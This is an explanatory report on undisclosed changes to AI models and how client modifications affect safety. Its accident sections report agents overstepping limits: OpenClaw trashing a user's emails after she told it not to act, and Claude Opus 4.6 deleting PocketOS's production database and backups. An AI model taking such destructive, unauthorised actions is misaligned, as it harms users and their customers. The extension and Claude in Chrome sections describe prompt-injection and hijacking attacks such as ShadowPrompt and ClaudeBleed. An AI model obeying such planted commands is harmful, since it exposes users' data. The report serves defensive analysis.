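In September 2025, Claude users were complaining about a block of text that Anthropic added to their messages once a conversation became long. In this "long conversation reminder", Anthropic instructed Claude, among other things, not to open with praise, to point out flaws in dubious theories, to watch for signs of mania or psychosis, and to drop a role-play if the user seemed confused about what Claude is.

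One copy of the reminder that circulated among users has eight paragraphs, all of which appear almost word for word in the Opus 4.1 prompt of August 5, 2025, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*. For users of that model, the reminder therefore repeated instructions that had been in the context since the first message.

The reminder repeated only some of the August prompt's instructions. It left out those telling Claude to be "natural, warm, and empathetic" in emotional conversations and to assume that an ambiguous request was legitimate. Late in a long chat, Claude would receive the cautious rules again just before it replied, while the friendlier ones were thousands of words back. That could explain why users found that Claude suddenly turned cold, even though none of the rules were new.

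The prompt that Anthropic published for Sonnet 4.5 on September 29 no longer contains the passages on praise, dubious theories, honest feedback and role-play. If Anthropic kept the old wording of the reminder, Sonnet 4.5 would have received those instructions for the first time partway through a conversation, so its users may have had a bigger surprise.

Anthropic mentions the reminder in the September 29 prompt but not in the August prompts. In the September prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations and that Anthropic may add reminders to the end of the user's message. It instructs Claude to follow them if relevant and otherwise continue normally. Users had noticed the reminders by then. Codependent AI, a blog about AI companions, dates its first post on the subject to September 10. Anthropic's prompt pages don't give the date the reminders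 began.

The reminder has an understandable safety purpose. In the August prompt, Anthropic asked Claude to stay alert for "escalating detachment from reality" even in conversations that begin harmlessly. Such detachment may develop over hundreds of messages, and by then an instruction given at the start has probably lost some of its influence. Anthropic hasn't published any measurement of whether the reminder helped.

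Users objected to the reminder's effect and to seeing it. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald argues that it turned Claude from a collaborator into a critic, whatever the subject. Claude repeated the reminder in its visible reasoning, so users could read an instruction to check them for mental illness. Fitzgerald quotes one user whose long conversations all ended up being about the reminder. His claims of serious psychological harm rest on a few unnamed users and his own experience, and he doesn't consider people the reminder might have helped.

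Fitzgerald's demand that safety mechanisms be invisible is also in tension with his demand that users know what changes and be able to refuse. An invisible reminder would still have changed the replies, and users would have had less evidence of the cause.

Mary Vale, who runs the blog Codependent AI with an AI persona called Simon, describes a night when she was vulnerable and Claude dropped the persona, treated their relationship as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. Her account, from April 2026, quotes a post she published days after the episode. It names Sonnet 4.5 as the model, although the episode came weeks before Anthropic's first published prompt for Sonnet 4.5. Her story illustrates how a false alarm can hurt someone, but it can't establish how common false alarms were.

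Officially, the reminder is still in use. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, lists it alongside five other reminders and warnings, including ones for images, ethics and intellectual property. In April 2026, Codependent AI claimed that Anthropic had toned the reminder down considerably after a petition, citing public reporting rather than the company. Anthropic publishes the reminder's name and purpose but not its text, so the claim can't be checked against its published prompts.

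By the standard above, the reminder was an undisclosed detail for some weeks. Anthropic had published nearly all of the wording but had not said it would repeat it. Its pledge covered system prompts, not additions to a user's message.

Anthropic's reminder appears in the user's turn, where userscripts also add text, so a user could imitate it. The constitution already makes Claude wary of such text, and Anthropic's prompt adds that a real reminder never loosens Claude's restrictions.

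### Silent routing in ChatGPT

In late September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had selected GPT-4o or another model complained of silent routing, meaning that OpenAI was answering their requests with a different model without telling them.

OpenAI had given some notice in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on September 2, 2025. It wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". For example, a conversation showing signs of acute distress might go to GPT-5-thinking. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and been harder to manipulate.

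On September 27, a user on X published data that appeared to show the switch happening. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley said that the router works message by message. When a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router may temporarily switch it to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

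The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only to users who asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn it off at the time, and quoted one subscriber who called the model menu "basically UI theater".

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) provides the most detailed user evidence. Lex examined 48 exchanges using the technical labels that ChatGPT's server sent with its replies, some of which named "gpt-5-chat-safety" as the model that had answered. The label was plain GPT-5 when Lex wrote "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model replied to "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used Lex's name for the assistant.

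This is good evidence that the switch happened and that a cheerful message could trigger it, but much weaker evidence of why. The two messages Lex calls an A/B test differ in both the praise and the name, and they followed different replies. Lex also picked out the messages that triggered the router and looked for what they had in common, which doesn't show how many similar messages went through normally.

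Lex's tests used GPT-5, so they aren't direct evidence about GPT-4o. The evidence for that part of the complaint comes mainly from Turley, who presented his statement as an explanation of the "strong reactions to 4o responses". His statement and OpenAI's earlier warning that the user's choice of model wouldn't matter make it very likely that the router affected GPT-4o users. OpenAI didn't say in either of its two statements how many users were affected.

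OpenAI's September 2 post gave acute distress as one example of a sensitive conversation. Lex accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself because the router reacted to much milder emotions, but this reads the post too strictly. Few readers would have guessed that "That's amazing" might count as sensitive, but OpenAI hadn't ruled it out.

The choice of replacement model is a stronger case for a gap between what OpenAI announced and what it did. OpenAI had announced a reasoning model, but the name in the labels, gpt-5-chat-safety, sounds like a chat model. Turley's statement also added a version of GPT-5 as a second possible destination. If gpt-5-chat-safety answers without reasoning first, OpenAI ran something different from what it had specifically described. This gap is narrow, and it is only probable because a name is weak evidence of how a model works. OpenAI did not tell users when it rerouted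 a message, but its general plan had been public for more than three weeks when they found the routing.

In February 2026, Codex users similarly complained that an older model had answered some of their requests for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's September post was about sensitive conversations in ChatGPT, so it didn't warn programmers about such a switch. The complaints alone don't show whether OpenAI had told Codex users about it elsewhere by February.

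Anthropic described a comparable switch in more detail. When a user of Claude Fable 5 asks about certain topics, mainly those where the model could do serious damage, Opus 5 may answer instead. The Opus 5 prompt includes a passage from Anthropic's blog in which the company names the replacement, admits that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and puts the average rate at less than 5% of sessions. This lets Opus 5 explain the switch to a puzzled user.

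OpenAI's September post didn't say how often the company switches requests to another model, and it named the receiving model only as an example. Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many replies come from the other model either, because one session can contain many requests. A public announcement also does little for users who haven't read it. A notice on each reply would tell them which model wrote it.

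### The rule against recreating games

In late October 2026, people using Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found a new rule in its prompt. It told Claude to build original games, games in a given genre and games based on the user's own designs, but not to "build a recreation of a specific existing game", even under a new name. Tom's Guide's *Claude rejects requests for AI video game clones* credits the discovery to a user on X. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games* dates the first sightings to around October 27.

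Addy Osmani of Anthropic confirmed the change, explaining that the company had added two sentences to the prompt Claude Code uses with Opus 5.5 because its usage policy forbids using Claude to infringe other people's intellectual property. IBTimes UK dates his statement to October 30, but news of it seems to have spread slowly. On November 1, *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) still reported that Anthropic had announced nothing and that the Claude Code changelog didn't mention the rule. Tom's Hardware published *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* a day later.

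The rule was therefore an instruction in the prompt, not a classifier or a change to the model. This is unusually well established because the users' copy matches the company's explanation.

It is a little less clear how the rule reached users. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic delivered it remotely, through a setting that users identified as "tengu_heron_brook", and that they found no way to switch it off locally. But Osmani announced a later correction as part of Claude Code version 2.1.317. These accounts are compatible if the remote setting turns on text that is already in the program. According to PiebaldAI's notes on the extracted prompts, the client adds large portions of them only under certain configurations. Either way, the model's instructions could change without the user installing anything.

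The most detailed complaint came from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who builds digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the physical games. The owner first called the work licensed, then admitted that the games' publishers hadn't authorised it. The work may therefore have been the kind of copying that Anthropic wanted to prevent, which makes the complaint a poor example of a false alarm.

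According to Constantin, Claude kept doing the work after the rule had reportedly been added to its prompt, and began to refuse only after the owner asked it to check whether the rule applied. The question made Claude consider two sentences in a very long prompt that had apparently had no effect until then. The refusals continued in new sessions on the same code. A commenter suggested that the project's saved memory or change history now contained the refusal, so each new session would start from it. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

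Anthropic conceded that the rule had also affected legitimate work. Osmani says in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* that it took effect even when people named a game only to describe the mechanics they wanted. Under the revised rule, users can name a game for that purpose, and Claude should build something original in the same genre. If they ask for a copy, Claude offers to make something similar.

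Tom's Hardware describes the original rule as a complete block, which overstates what two sentences in a prompt can do. The Conflict Simulations sessions worked for a while even though the rule was apparently in place. Some refusals that users blamed on the rule had a different cause, and removing the two sentences wouldn't have prevented them. Constantin mentions one developer whose anti-cheat code triggered Claude Code's separate cybersecurity safeguards, and another who had asked for a security review of their own game.

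The rule was an undisclosed detail, not a gap. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code, and its usage policy already prohibited the infringement. The rule's absence from the changelog would be a gap only if Anthropic had promised to record prompt changes there. Users still had good reason to complain, because a paid tool had begun refusing work with no notice where they would look for it.

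### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Captured request | The text that the client sent | Anything the server added afterwards |
| Response label | Which model the server named | Whether that name describes the model that ran |
| Prompt extracted from a program file | Text that the client is able to send | Whether it sent that text in a given session |
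| A model's own account of its instructions | A lead to follow up | Whether the model repeated, paraphrased or invented them |
| Statistical test of model identity | That two services behave differently | Why they differ |

Capturing requests is most useful with coding clients, which assemble most of the prompt on the user's machine. When Willison asked Claude Code about one of its features, it consulted its own online documentation. He then intercepted its system prompt and found the instruction that caused this. Capturing requests would not reveal the long conversation reminder if Anthropic adds it after the message leaves the browser. Users found the reminder in the reasoning text, but providers now withhold or summarise that text, so hidden instructions are harder to find this way.

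A response label comes from the provider's server, so it is hard for the provider to dismiss. But anyone can edit the data in their browser before taking a screenshot, so a single label is convincing only when other people can reproduce it. Providers can also replace a model and keep the same name.

A model's account of its instructions is more credible when repeated attempts produce the same text, because an invented prompt would be more likely to vary. Willison tried several ways of getting ChatGPT to print the prompt for its study mode, which guides students through a problem. He got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably real. OpenAI had also already said that the feature ran on custom instructions.

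Codependent AI describes a conversation from October 2025 in which the Simon persona reported a hidden instruction to treat the user as potentially malicious, then refused to obey it. The post paraphrases the instruction, so its account deserves much less trust than one that quotes the text. The instruction may have been a real safety warning, or the model may have made it up to suit a dramatic scene.

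Turley's advice to ask ChatGPT which model is active has a related weakness. The router works on single messages, so the question may go to the original model even if a different one wrote the last reply. Even an accurate answer would identify only the model answering that question.

### Testing for a different model

A statistical test can check for a model switch without relying on labels or the model's description of itself. The tester sends the same question many times to the suspect service and to a reference known to run the advertised model, then compares the answers. Asked to name a random fruit, one model might answer "mango" half the time and another a fifth of the time.

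The calculation for testing a patch works here too. With the same error rates and those illustrative figures, the number of answers needed from each service is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.30² ≈ 36.

A complete model substitution can be easy to detect if the tester finds a question that the advertised model and its replacement answer differently. In practice, the tester would use many questions, because nobody knows in advance which ones will reveal an unknown replacement.

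Occasional routing is far harder to detect. If the provider sends a random 5% of requests to the second model, the share of "mango" answers falls only from 50% to 48.5%, and the test needs about 17,400 answers from each service. A difference 20 times smaller requires roughly 400 times as many answers, or slightly more in this example.

Such a test could miss topic-based routing altogether. OpenAI's router reacted to emotional messages, so a million questions about fruit might never trigger it. The tester would have to send the kind of message that led to users' complaints, repeat it in fresh conversations, and compare the answers with those from a service known not to use the router. Lex's pair of messages would be a reasonable starting point, with the praise and the name varied separately.

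Outsiders also have no reference copy of a proprietary hosted model. Anyone can run a downloadable model and compare its output with that of a company selling access to the same model. Only OpenAI can run GPT-4o, so users can compare ChatGPT only with another OpenAI service, such as the API. Even if both services use the same model, their outputs could differ because of the system prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort or the user's saved preferences.

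If a test can detect only differences of at least 30 percentage points, a negative result is little evidence against a replacement that closely resembles the original. For most users, checking a label that others can reproduce is easier than running a statistical test and identifies more specifically which model answered. A test is most useful when the server sends no label or there is reason to doubt its label.

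## Which safety protections remain when a user changes the client?

Protections on the provider's servers keep working whichever client sends the request. Protections inside the client remain only if the modification doesn't change or remove them, and a replacement harness has only those its maker builds in. The table compares a style script such as Caveman Mode, a prompt patch made with a tool such as tweakcc, and a replacement harness such as OpenCode or Pi that uses the same provider's model.

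| Protection | What it prevents | Style script | Prompt patch | Replacement harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Help with serious harm; obedience to planted instructions | Remains | Remains, but new instructions can shift behaviour | Remains, but refusals can weaken |
| Safety classifiers on the server | Prohibited requests and answers | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Account monitoring | Repeated misuse | Remains | Remains | Remains, though the provider may see only the harness maker's account |
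| System prompt | Careless or unwanted behaviour | Remains | Only the passages the user keeps | Lost, unless the maker writes a substitute |
| Permission requests | Commands and edits the user doesn't want | Remain | Remain, unless the patch also changes the client's code | Depends on the harness |
| Automated review of actions | Dangerous commands when nobody is asked | Remains | Remains, with the same exception | Usually lost |
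| Sandbox | Damage outside permitted folders and websites | Remains | Remains, if the user had turned it on | Depends on the harness |
| Warnings on the page | Misplaced trust in an answer | May disappear | Remain, with the same exception | Depends on the harness |

### Protections on the server

Anthropic commissioned a test that gives some idea of how much protection training provides by itself. The firm Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that coding assistants would read, making ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), with Claude Code's permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% of attacks on its latest models succeeded. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if three models each faced the full set. In the equivalent Codex mode, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded.

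The protection that remains after a user removes the client's checks depends heavily on the model. But these runs used the providers' own clients, so they don't show that the Claude models would resist as well in Pi. The older Sonnet 4.6 did much worse against a different set of attacks in the *ClawSafety* tests, and GPT-5.2's refusals weakened in some scientific harnesses.

Server-side classifiers work whether or not the model itself would refuse a request. A Claude Code user who deleted the entire system prompt would still encounter the cybersecurity safeguards that stopped one developer's anti-cheat work.

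Account monitoring looks for patterns that a single request may not reveal. Anthropic mentions a "safety pipeline" that flags Claude Code sessions for review, but doesn't say what triggers it. Changing the client doesn't remove this kind of check, because the user still has to authenticate with an account. If a harness maker buys model access and resells it, though, the provider may be unable to tell the maker's customers apart.

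### Protections in the client

A style script can't delete the system prompt, but a patch or a replacement harness for a coding client can. As Anthropic notes, the client enforces Claude Code's permission rules, so rewriting the prompt doesn't loosen them, but some of tweakcc's other patches do.

Claude Code's auto mode depends on both the client and the server. A second model, which runs on a server, reviews risky actions in place of the user. Claude Code controls when that model is called, so a harness that never sends it an action gets no review. When auto mode is on, Anthropic also scans incoming web pages and files for planted instructions, but it doesn't specify whether it does this for other clients. A harness built on Anthropic's Agent SDK can use auto mode and, according to Anthropic, keeps certain checks on deletions of critical folders.

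Slides from UT Austin distinguish between what the assistant can access and when it must ask for permission, which users often confuse. Permission requests mainly govern when the assistant must ask. A sandbox limits what it can access, and the operating system enforces those limits even when the model is wrong about what it is doing.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so someone who moves to a harness without one may not lose any protection they were using. According to Anthropic, the sandbox covers shell commands but not the client's own file tools or the add-on programs that connect it to other services. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything. A review by the security firm NCC Group notes that some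 other coding agents also leave sandboxing off, and that how it works varies by operating system.

Warnings are the easiest protection to lose on a chat page. A script that hides clutter might also hide a notice that answers can contain errors. The model's answer is the same, but the reader may trust it more than they should.

### Why the server can't rely on the client

MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the long-recognised error of relying on the client to protect the server. Suppose a shop's server changes a customer's address whenever the client reports that the customer has logged in. Anyone who controls the client can make it send that report, so the server has to check the login itself.

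A safeguard against a determined misuser therefore has to work on the server or in the model. A safety instruction in a coding client's prompt is not enough on its own, because the misuser may be able to edit it.

The rule applies only to mechanisms intended to protect the server. A permission request mostly protects the user's files from the model's mistakes, so it makes sense to run it on the user's machine, and the user's ability to turn it off isn't a design flaw in the same sense.

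Client-side checks also work well for people who aren't trying to defeat them. MITRE recommends repeating these checks on the server but still considers them useful, partly because they alert users to their mistakes. Most people who install a style script just want shorter answers, so a warning or confirmation step can still prevent an accident for them, although it would barely slow down an attacker.

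### Who bears the risk

Some modifications put only the person who makes them at risk. For example, a programmer may turn off every permission request on a spare computer that holds nothing valuable. Claude Code has a mode for this, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it first prompts the user to accept responsibility for what happens. There is little reason to stop an informed adult from accepting that risk.

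Users who modify a client can accept the risk only for themselves. If a programmer's computer holds a company's customer records, those customers haven't agreed to the risk, and neither have the people a misuser might target. Server-side protections matter most for deliberate misuse, but they may do little to prevent accidents with other people's data, because a command to delete a database can look like ordinary maintenance.

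A user can also lose a protection without knowing it was there. Someone who dislikes Claude's terse summaries might replace the whole system prompt, which would remove the safety instructions along with the style rules. *修改系統提示詞*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to modifying system prompts, calls adding text to the standard prompt the lowest-risk customisation.

Less drastic choices can have a similar effect. A developer who builds on the Agent SDK and leaves the system prompt setting blank gets a minimal prompt that supports little beyond tool calls, whereas running Claude Code from a script uses the full prompt. A custom output style drops the coding instructions by default, including their guidance on security, and a user who only wanted a different tone could easily fail to notice.

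These accidental losses are probably the most relevant risk for ordinary users of patches and custom prompts. They are also the easiest to reduce, because a user who can see that a change removes a safety instruction can put it back.

### The OpenClaw email accident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. In posts that Willison reproduced on February 23, she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the conversation and lost her instruction.

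OpenClaw then ran commands to move old emails to the trash. Yue's screenshot shows that she asked at 6:00 p.m. what was going on, then sent three messages over the next three minutes telling it to stop. The commands continued until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the program.

The basic account is credible, but it comes from Yue's own posts and screenshot. The extent of the damage is unclear. Yue wrote that she watched OpenClaw "speedrun deleting" her inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that OpenClaw "attempted to delete emails".

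Her explanation may also be incomplete. Compaction explains how the ban on acting disappeared, but it doesn't fully explain why the model started deleting emails when she had asked for suggestions. Another user suggested that OpenClaw had standing instructions to be proactive. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had already deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find, but that she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out yet.

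### Would an official client have prevented it?

The closest comparison to OpenClaw is Claude Code doing the same job through the same kind of command-line email program, since OpenClaw isn't a modified copy of an official email assistant and these accounts don't name the model behind it. Whether Claude Code would have prevented the accident depends on its permission mode.

At the time, Claude Code started in Manual mode by default, in which it asks before running most commands. It would very probably have stopped at the first deletion and asked Yue for approval. Compaction couldn't have removed that step, because it is in the client's code, not in the conversation. If she had refused without adding a comment, Claude Code would have ended the turn.

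Many people don't keep that protection, though. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In a bypassed session, the official client would probably have allowed the deletions.

Auto mode, which became the default on most individual and team plans in August, is a less certain safeguard here. Its reviewing model treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block an action. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message containing it. Yue's ban could have disappeared from this check the same way. The standard rules might still have blocked the commands, since they cover some deletions of things Claude didn't create, though they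 don't mention email specifically.

Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a boundary that has to hold. Claude Code stores the rule outside the conversation and applies it in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission requests. OpenClaw failed partly because Yue's most important instruction existed only as text in the conversation, which the harness could drop when summarising. Claude Code users who state a boundary only in the chat face the same risk.

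### The PocketOS deletion

A second accident, in April 2026, harmed people who had no say in how the assistant was set up. PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, was using Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a third-party harness. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the model hit a login problem during a routine task and deleted a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held PocketOS's live database and its recent backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers.

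The model had apparently received a written rule against destructive commands. The version Gizmodo quoted forbids destructive or irreversible *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git manages versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover a storage volume. Most people would have applied the same caution to the volume, and the same point appears in the model's later "confession". But Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the model's explanation of its own behaviour.

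Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that one request to Railway could erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, and that the available access token had broad permissions. A token with narrower permissions or a separate backup would have limited the damage, whichever client was used.

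Claude Code in Manual mode should have prompted the user for approval before the request, and auto mode now has rules against this kind of deletion, but neither protection is guaranteed to work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorised. In the missed cases, the model usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic's internal incident log also includes deleted remote branches, an engineer's access token uploaded to a shared computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database.

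These two accidents show that third-party harnesses can fail badly. Determining whether they fail more often than official ones would require accident counts and usage figures for both.

### Modifications that add protection

Some users change a client to make it safer. They can forbid particular tools, run the client in an isolated container, or add a hook, a small program that inspects each command before it runs. Claude Code officially supports all three. A replacement harness can also be stricter than the original, as OpenHands was when it paused for approval in tests by Qu and colleagues. It can include a sandbox too. Anthropic has published its sandboxing code and, in *Beyond permission prompts*, invites people who build their own agents to use it.

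A local log of every command can show what happened in an accident, though it can't prevent one. The log would be better evidence than the model's own explanation, which is what Crane asked for. It also needs protection, and by default auto mode blocks Claude from altering its own session records.

Removing confusing instructions could also help, though there is little evidence for this. If a prompt contains one instruction to act without asking and another to wait, deleting the first should make the model's behaviour more predictable. But Yue had tried something similar before her accident, and Qu and colleagues found that deleting one passage made Claude more likely to overstep. A user who trims a prompt for clarity can easily remove a useful sentence.

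Stricter permissions also have a drawback, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of them. In its study, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among routine ones. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was using these results to promote auto mode. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than Yue did with her own email. But the decline over a session is still a good reason to doubt that more approval requests always mean more safety. Someone who wants a stricter client will probably gain more by forbidding a few irreversible actions than by approving every command by hand. A sandbox is a useful addition because a deny rule matches a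 command's text and can miss a different command with the same effect.

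## How can a script or extension harm the person who installs it?

A script that adds "be concise" to every message needs permission to read and change the chat page, and the browser can't limit it to adding those words. Code with this access can also copy the user's prompts and the assistant's replies, send its own prompts, and change an answer before the user reads it. Users therefore have to trust whoever wrote the code and whoever controls its updates.

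The usual protections don't help much. Encryption protects text travelling between the browser and the server, but the text is readable in the page itself. The provider's classifiers look for harmful content, and if a script or extension sends a request to summarise last week's emails, that request contains none. It also comes from the user's account, in a session the user opened.

Chrome extensions must declare the sites where their scripts run, and the user accepts that access during installation. But an extension that steals chats can request the same access to ChatGPT as a prompt library.

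### Man-in-the-Prompt

LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* named this problem Man-in-the-Prompt in 2025. LayerX sells browser security, so it has an interest in making the danger look large. According to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, the company tested the method against ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek. It published demonstrations for ChatGPT and Gemini.

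LayerX's test extension prompted ChatGPT out of the user's sight, sent the answers to an outside log and deleted the conversation, so the user would have found no trace of it in the chat history. In the Gemini demonstration, the extension used the assistant's side panel in Google Workspace, Google's office suite. Gemini can read every email and document the user can open there, including files shared by colleagues, so one employee's extension can expose other people's documents.

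LayerX claims that any browser extension can do this, even without special permissions. But by its own explanation, the extension needs scripting access to the page, which an extension that runs only on a weather site doesn't have. Such access is not unusual. LayerX names three apparently legitimate prompt managers in the Chrome Web Store that read and write prompts. It also reports that 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension, though that figure doesn't measure how many extensions can reach a chat page.

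Google told LayerX that this wasn't a software vulnerability, and LayerX agreed that it didn't need an entry in the public catalogue of such flaws. That seems right, because the browser and the chat page both worked as designed, but it also means users have no patch to wait for.

### How many AI extensions are malicious?

*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) examined 5,551 extensions that appeared in the Chrome Web Store between January 1 and September 15, 2025, and had AI-related words in their name or description. The three researchers, who work for Palo Alto Networks, another security company, looked for warning signs in the store listing (such as a developer with a poor record), in the code (such as deliberately unreadable passages) and in the running extension's network traffic. They then reviewed the suspicious extensions by hand.

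The study found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had detected before, or 2.8% of the sample. A user's chance of installing one could be much higher or lower, because the count gives an extension with ten users the same weight as one with a million. The method may also have missed some malicious extensions.

The researchers added 187 malicious extensions from earlier public reports, for a total of 341, and classed 29 of the 341 as related to generative AI. The paper is inconsistent about where the 29 came from. According to one passage, the new search found them all, but the paper's list has 30 entries, 18 of them credited to earlier reports. If the list is right, only 12 of the 154 newly found extensions are related to generative AI, the paper's main focus.

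These extensions had other purposes besides stealing chats. Some redirected users' searches or web traffic, which can earn the attacker commissions or lead people to unwanted software. Names such as "Claude search" and "Perplexity search" used brands that users already trusted.

### Extensions that collected conversations

In March 2026, Microsoft described a group of fake AI assistants for Chrome and Edge, including one called "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more". These extensions recorded users' chats with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and the full address of nearly every page they visited, including internal company sites. They sent everything to the attacker's servers at intervals.

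Others reported about 900,000 installs, close to the million users that AIPRM and WebChatGPT each had on Chrome. Microsoft's own monitoring detected activity in more than 20,000 organisations. The data collection was large in scale, though the number of installs isn't the number of victims.

Users could at first decline the data collection, but later updates switched it back on without clear notice. Microsoft also saw browsers with built-in AI agents download these extensions without the user's explicit approval. An agent that picks extensions by name and description can be fooled by the same imitation as a person, and the user may then not know there is an extension to check.

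Extensions can also record the chats of people who have never tried to modify an assistant. Notebookcheck's *Malicious ad-blocker extensions caught secretly reading users' AI chats* reported on June 30, 2026, that two ad blockers had been recording conversations on eight AI services. Smart Adblocker had about 80,000 users and Adblock for Browser about 10,000. Both did block ads, so users had little reason to be suspicious. They stored up to 10,000 characters of each prompt and 30,000 of each reply, along with the model's name and whether the user had a paid plan.

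The ad blockers asked for consent to "Enhanced Protection" without mentioning AI chats, and their Firefox versions claimed to collect no data, so even a user who read the description carefully would have been misled about what they collected.

### Altered answers

An extension can also do harm without stealing anything. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that give unsuspecting programmers insecure code through ChatGPT. One edits the custom instructions of a stolen account. The other uses a browser extension to change the user's prompt or the code that ChatGPT returns. The researchers could introduce 13 classes of weakness from MITRE's catalogue. The extension needed access to the ChatGPT page, the clipboard and an outside server, which is less access than many popular extensions request.

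They then tested whether people with experience in programming and security would notice the planted weaknesses. In the custom instructions experiment, 7 of 8 participants missed them, as did 10 of 13 in the extension experiment. Together that is 17 of 21, or 81%, though with so few participants the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 95%. Even 58% would be a good reason not to rely on reading the code. But programmers also overlook accidental mistakes, so these results don't show that planted weaknesses are especially hard to spot. Thirteen of the 21 participants said they had rarely or never considered such an attack.

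A user who suspects an extension of altering a conversation can open that conversation on a device without the extension. If the extension changed the answer only on the screen, the other device will show the original, which is still on the provider's server. If it changed the prompt, the stored message should contain words the user never typed. This check wouldn't reveal a change to the custom instructions, which are visible only in the account settings. Ryu and colleagues report that in June 2025, ChatGPT didn't notify users when someone changed their custom instructions, even from another continent.

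Automated security tests of the finished code are probably a better defence than either check, because they don't depend on how the weakness got there.

### When the assistant can act in the browser

On an ordinary chat page, a malicious extension can access the conversation and whatever the assistant can look up. If the assistant can click buttons and send emails, the extension may be able to do so too. Anthropic's Chrome extension, Claude in Chrome, reads web pages, fills in forms and moves between sites using the user's existing logins. Researchers found several ways to give it commands that appeared to come from the user. They also found a related flaw in Dispatch, a feature that sends tasks to Anthropic's desktop app.

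| Flaw | Who could exploit it | What went wrong | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | Any website the user visited | Claude in Chrome trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, and one of them ran another company's faulty code | Complete by February 2026 |
| ClaudeBleed | Another extension with a script on claude.ai | Claude in Chrome checked which site a command came from, but not which script | Partial fix in May 2026 |
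| Forged clicks | Another extension with a script on claude.ai | Claude in Chrome accepted clicks made by a script | Unfixed in July 2026; no public confirmation of a fix since |
| Dispatch | Another extension with a script on claude.ai | Dispatch accepted commands from any signed-in claude.ai session | Exploitable in early November 2026; Anthropic plans to retire Dispatch |

ShadowPrompt was the most dangerous of these in one respect, because the victim didn't have to install anything malicious. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes how visiting a hostile page was enough to send Claude a prompt as if the user had written it. An attacker could then have read the user's email or sent messages in their name. The vulnerable extension had more than 3 million users.

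Koi, which sells extension security, reported the flaw on December 26, 2025. Anthropic fixed it on January 15 by making the extension accept messages only from claude.ai itself. The outside company fixed its own component on February 19. Koi advises users to check that they have version 1.0.41 or later of the extension.

The January fix blocked other websites but not other extensions, because extensions' scripts can run inside the claude.ai page. LayerX reported this flaw, ClaudeBleed, on April 27, 2026. Its researchers used an extension with no declared special permissions to make Claude share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email and take code from a private repository. Claude judges a web page partly by its visible text, so the researchers could also make a forbidden action look harmless by changing that text. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* notes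 that defenders may then find nothing obviously malicious.

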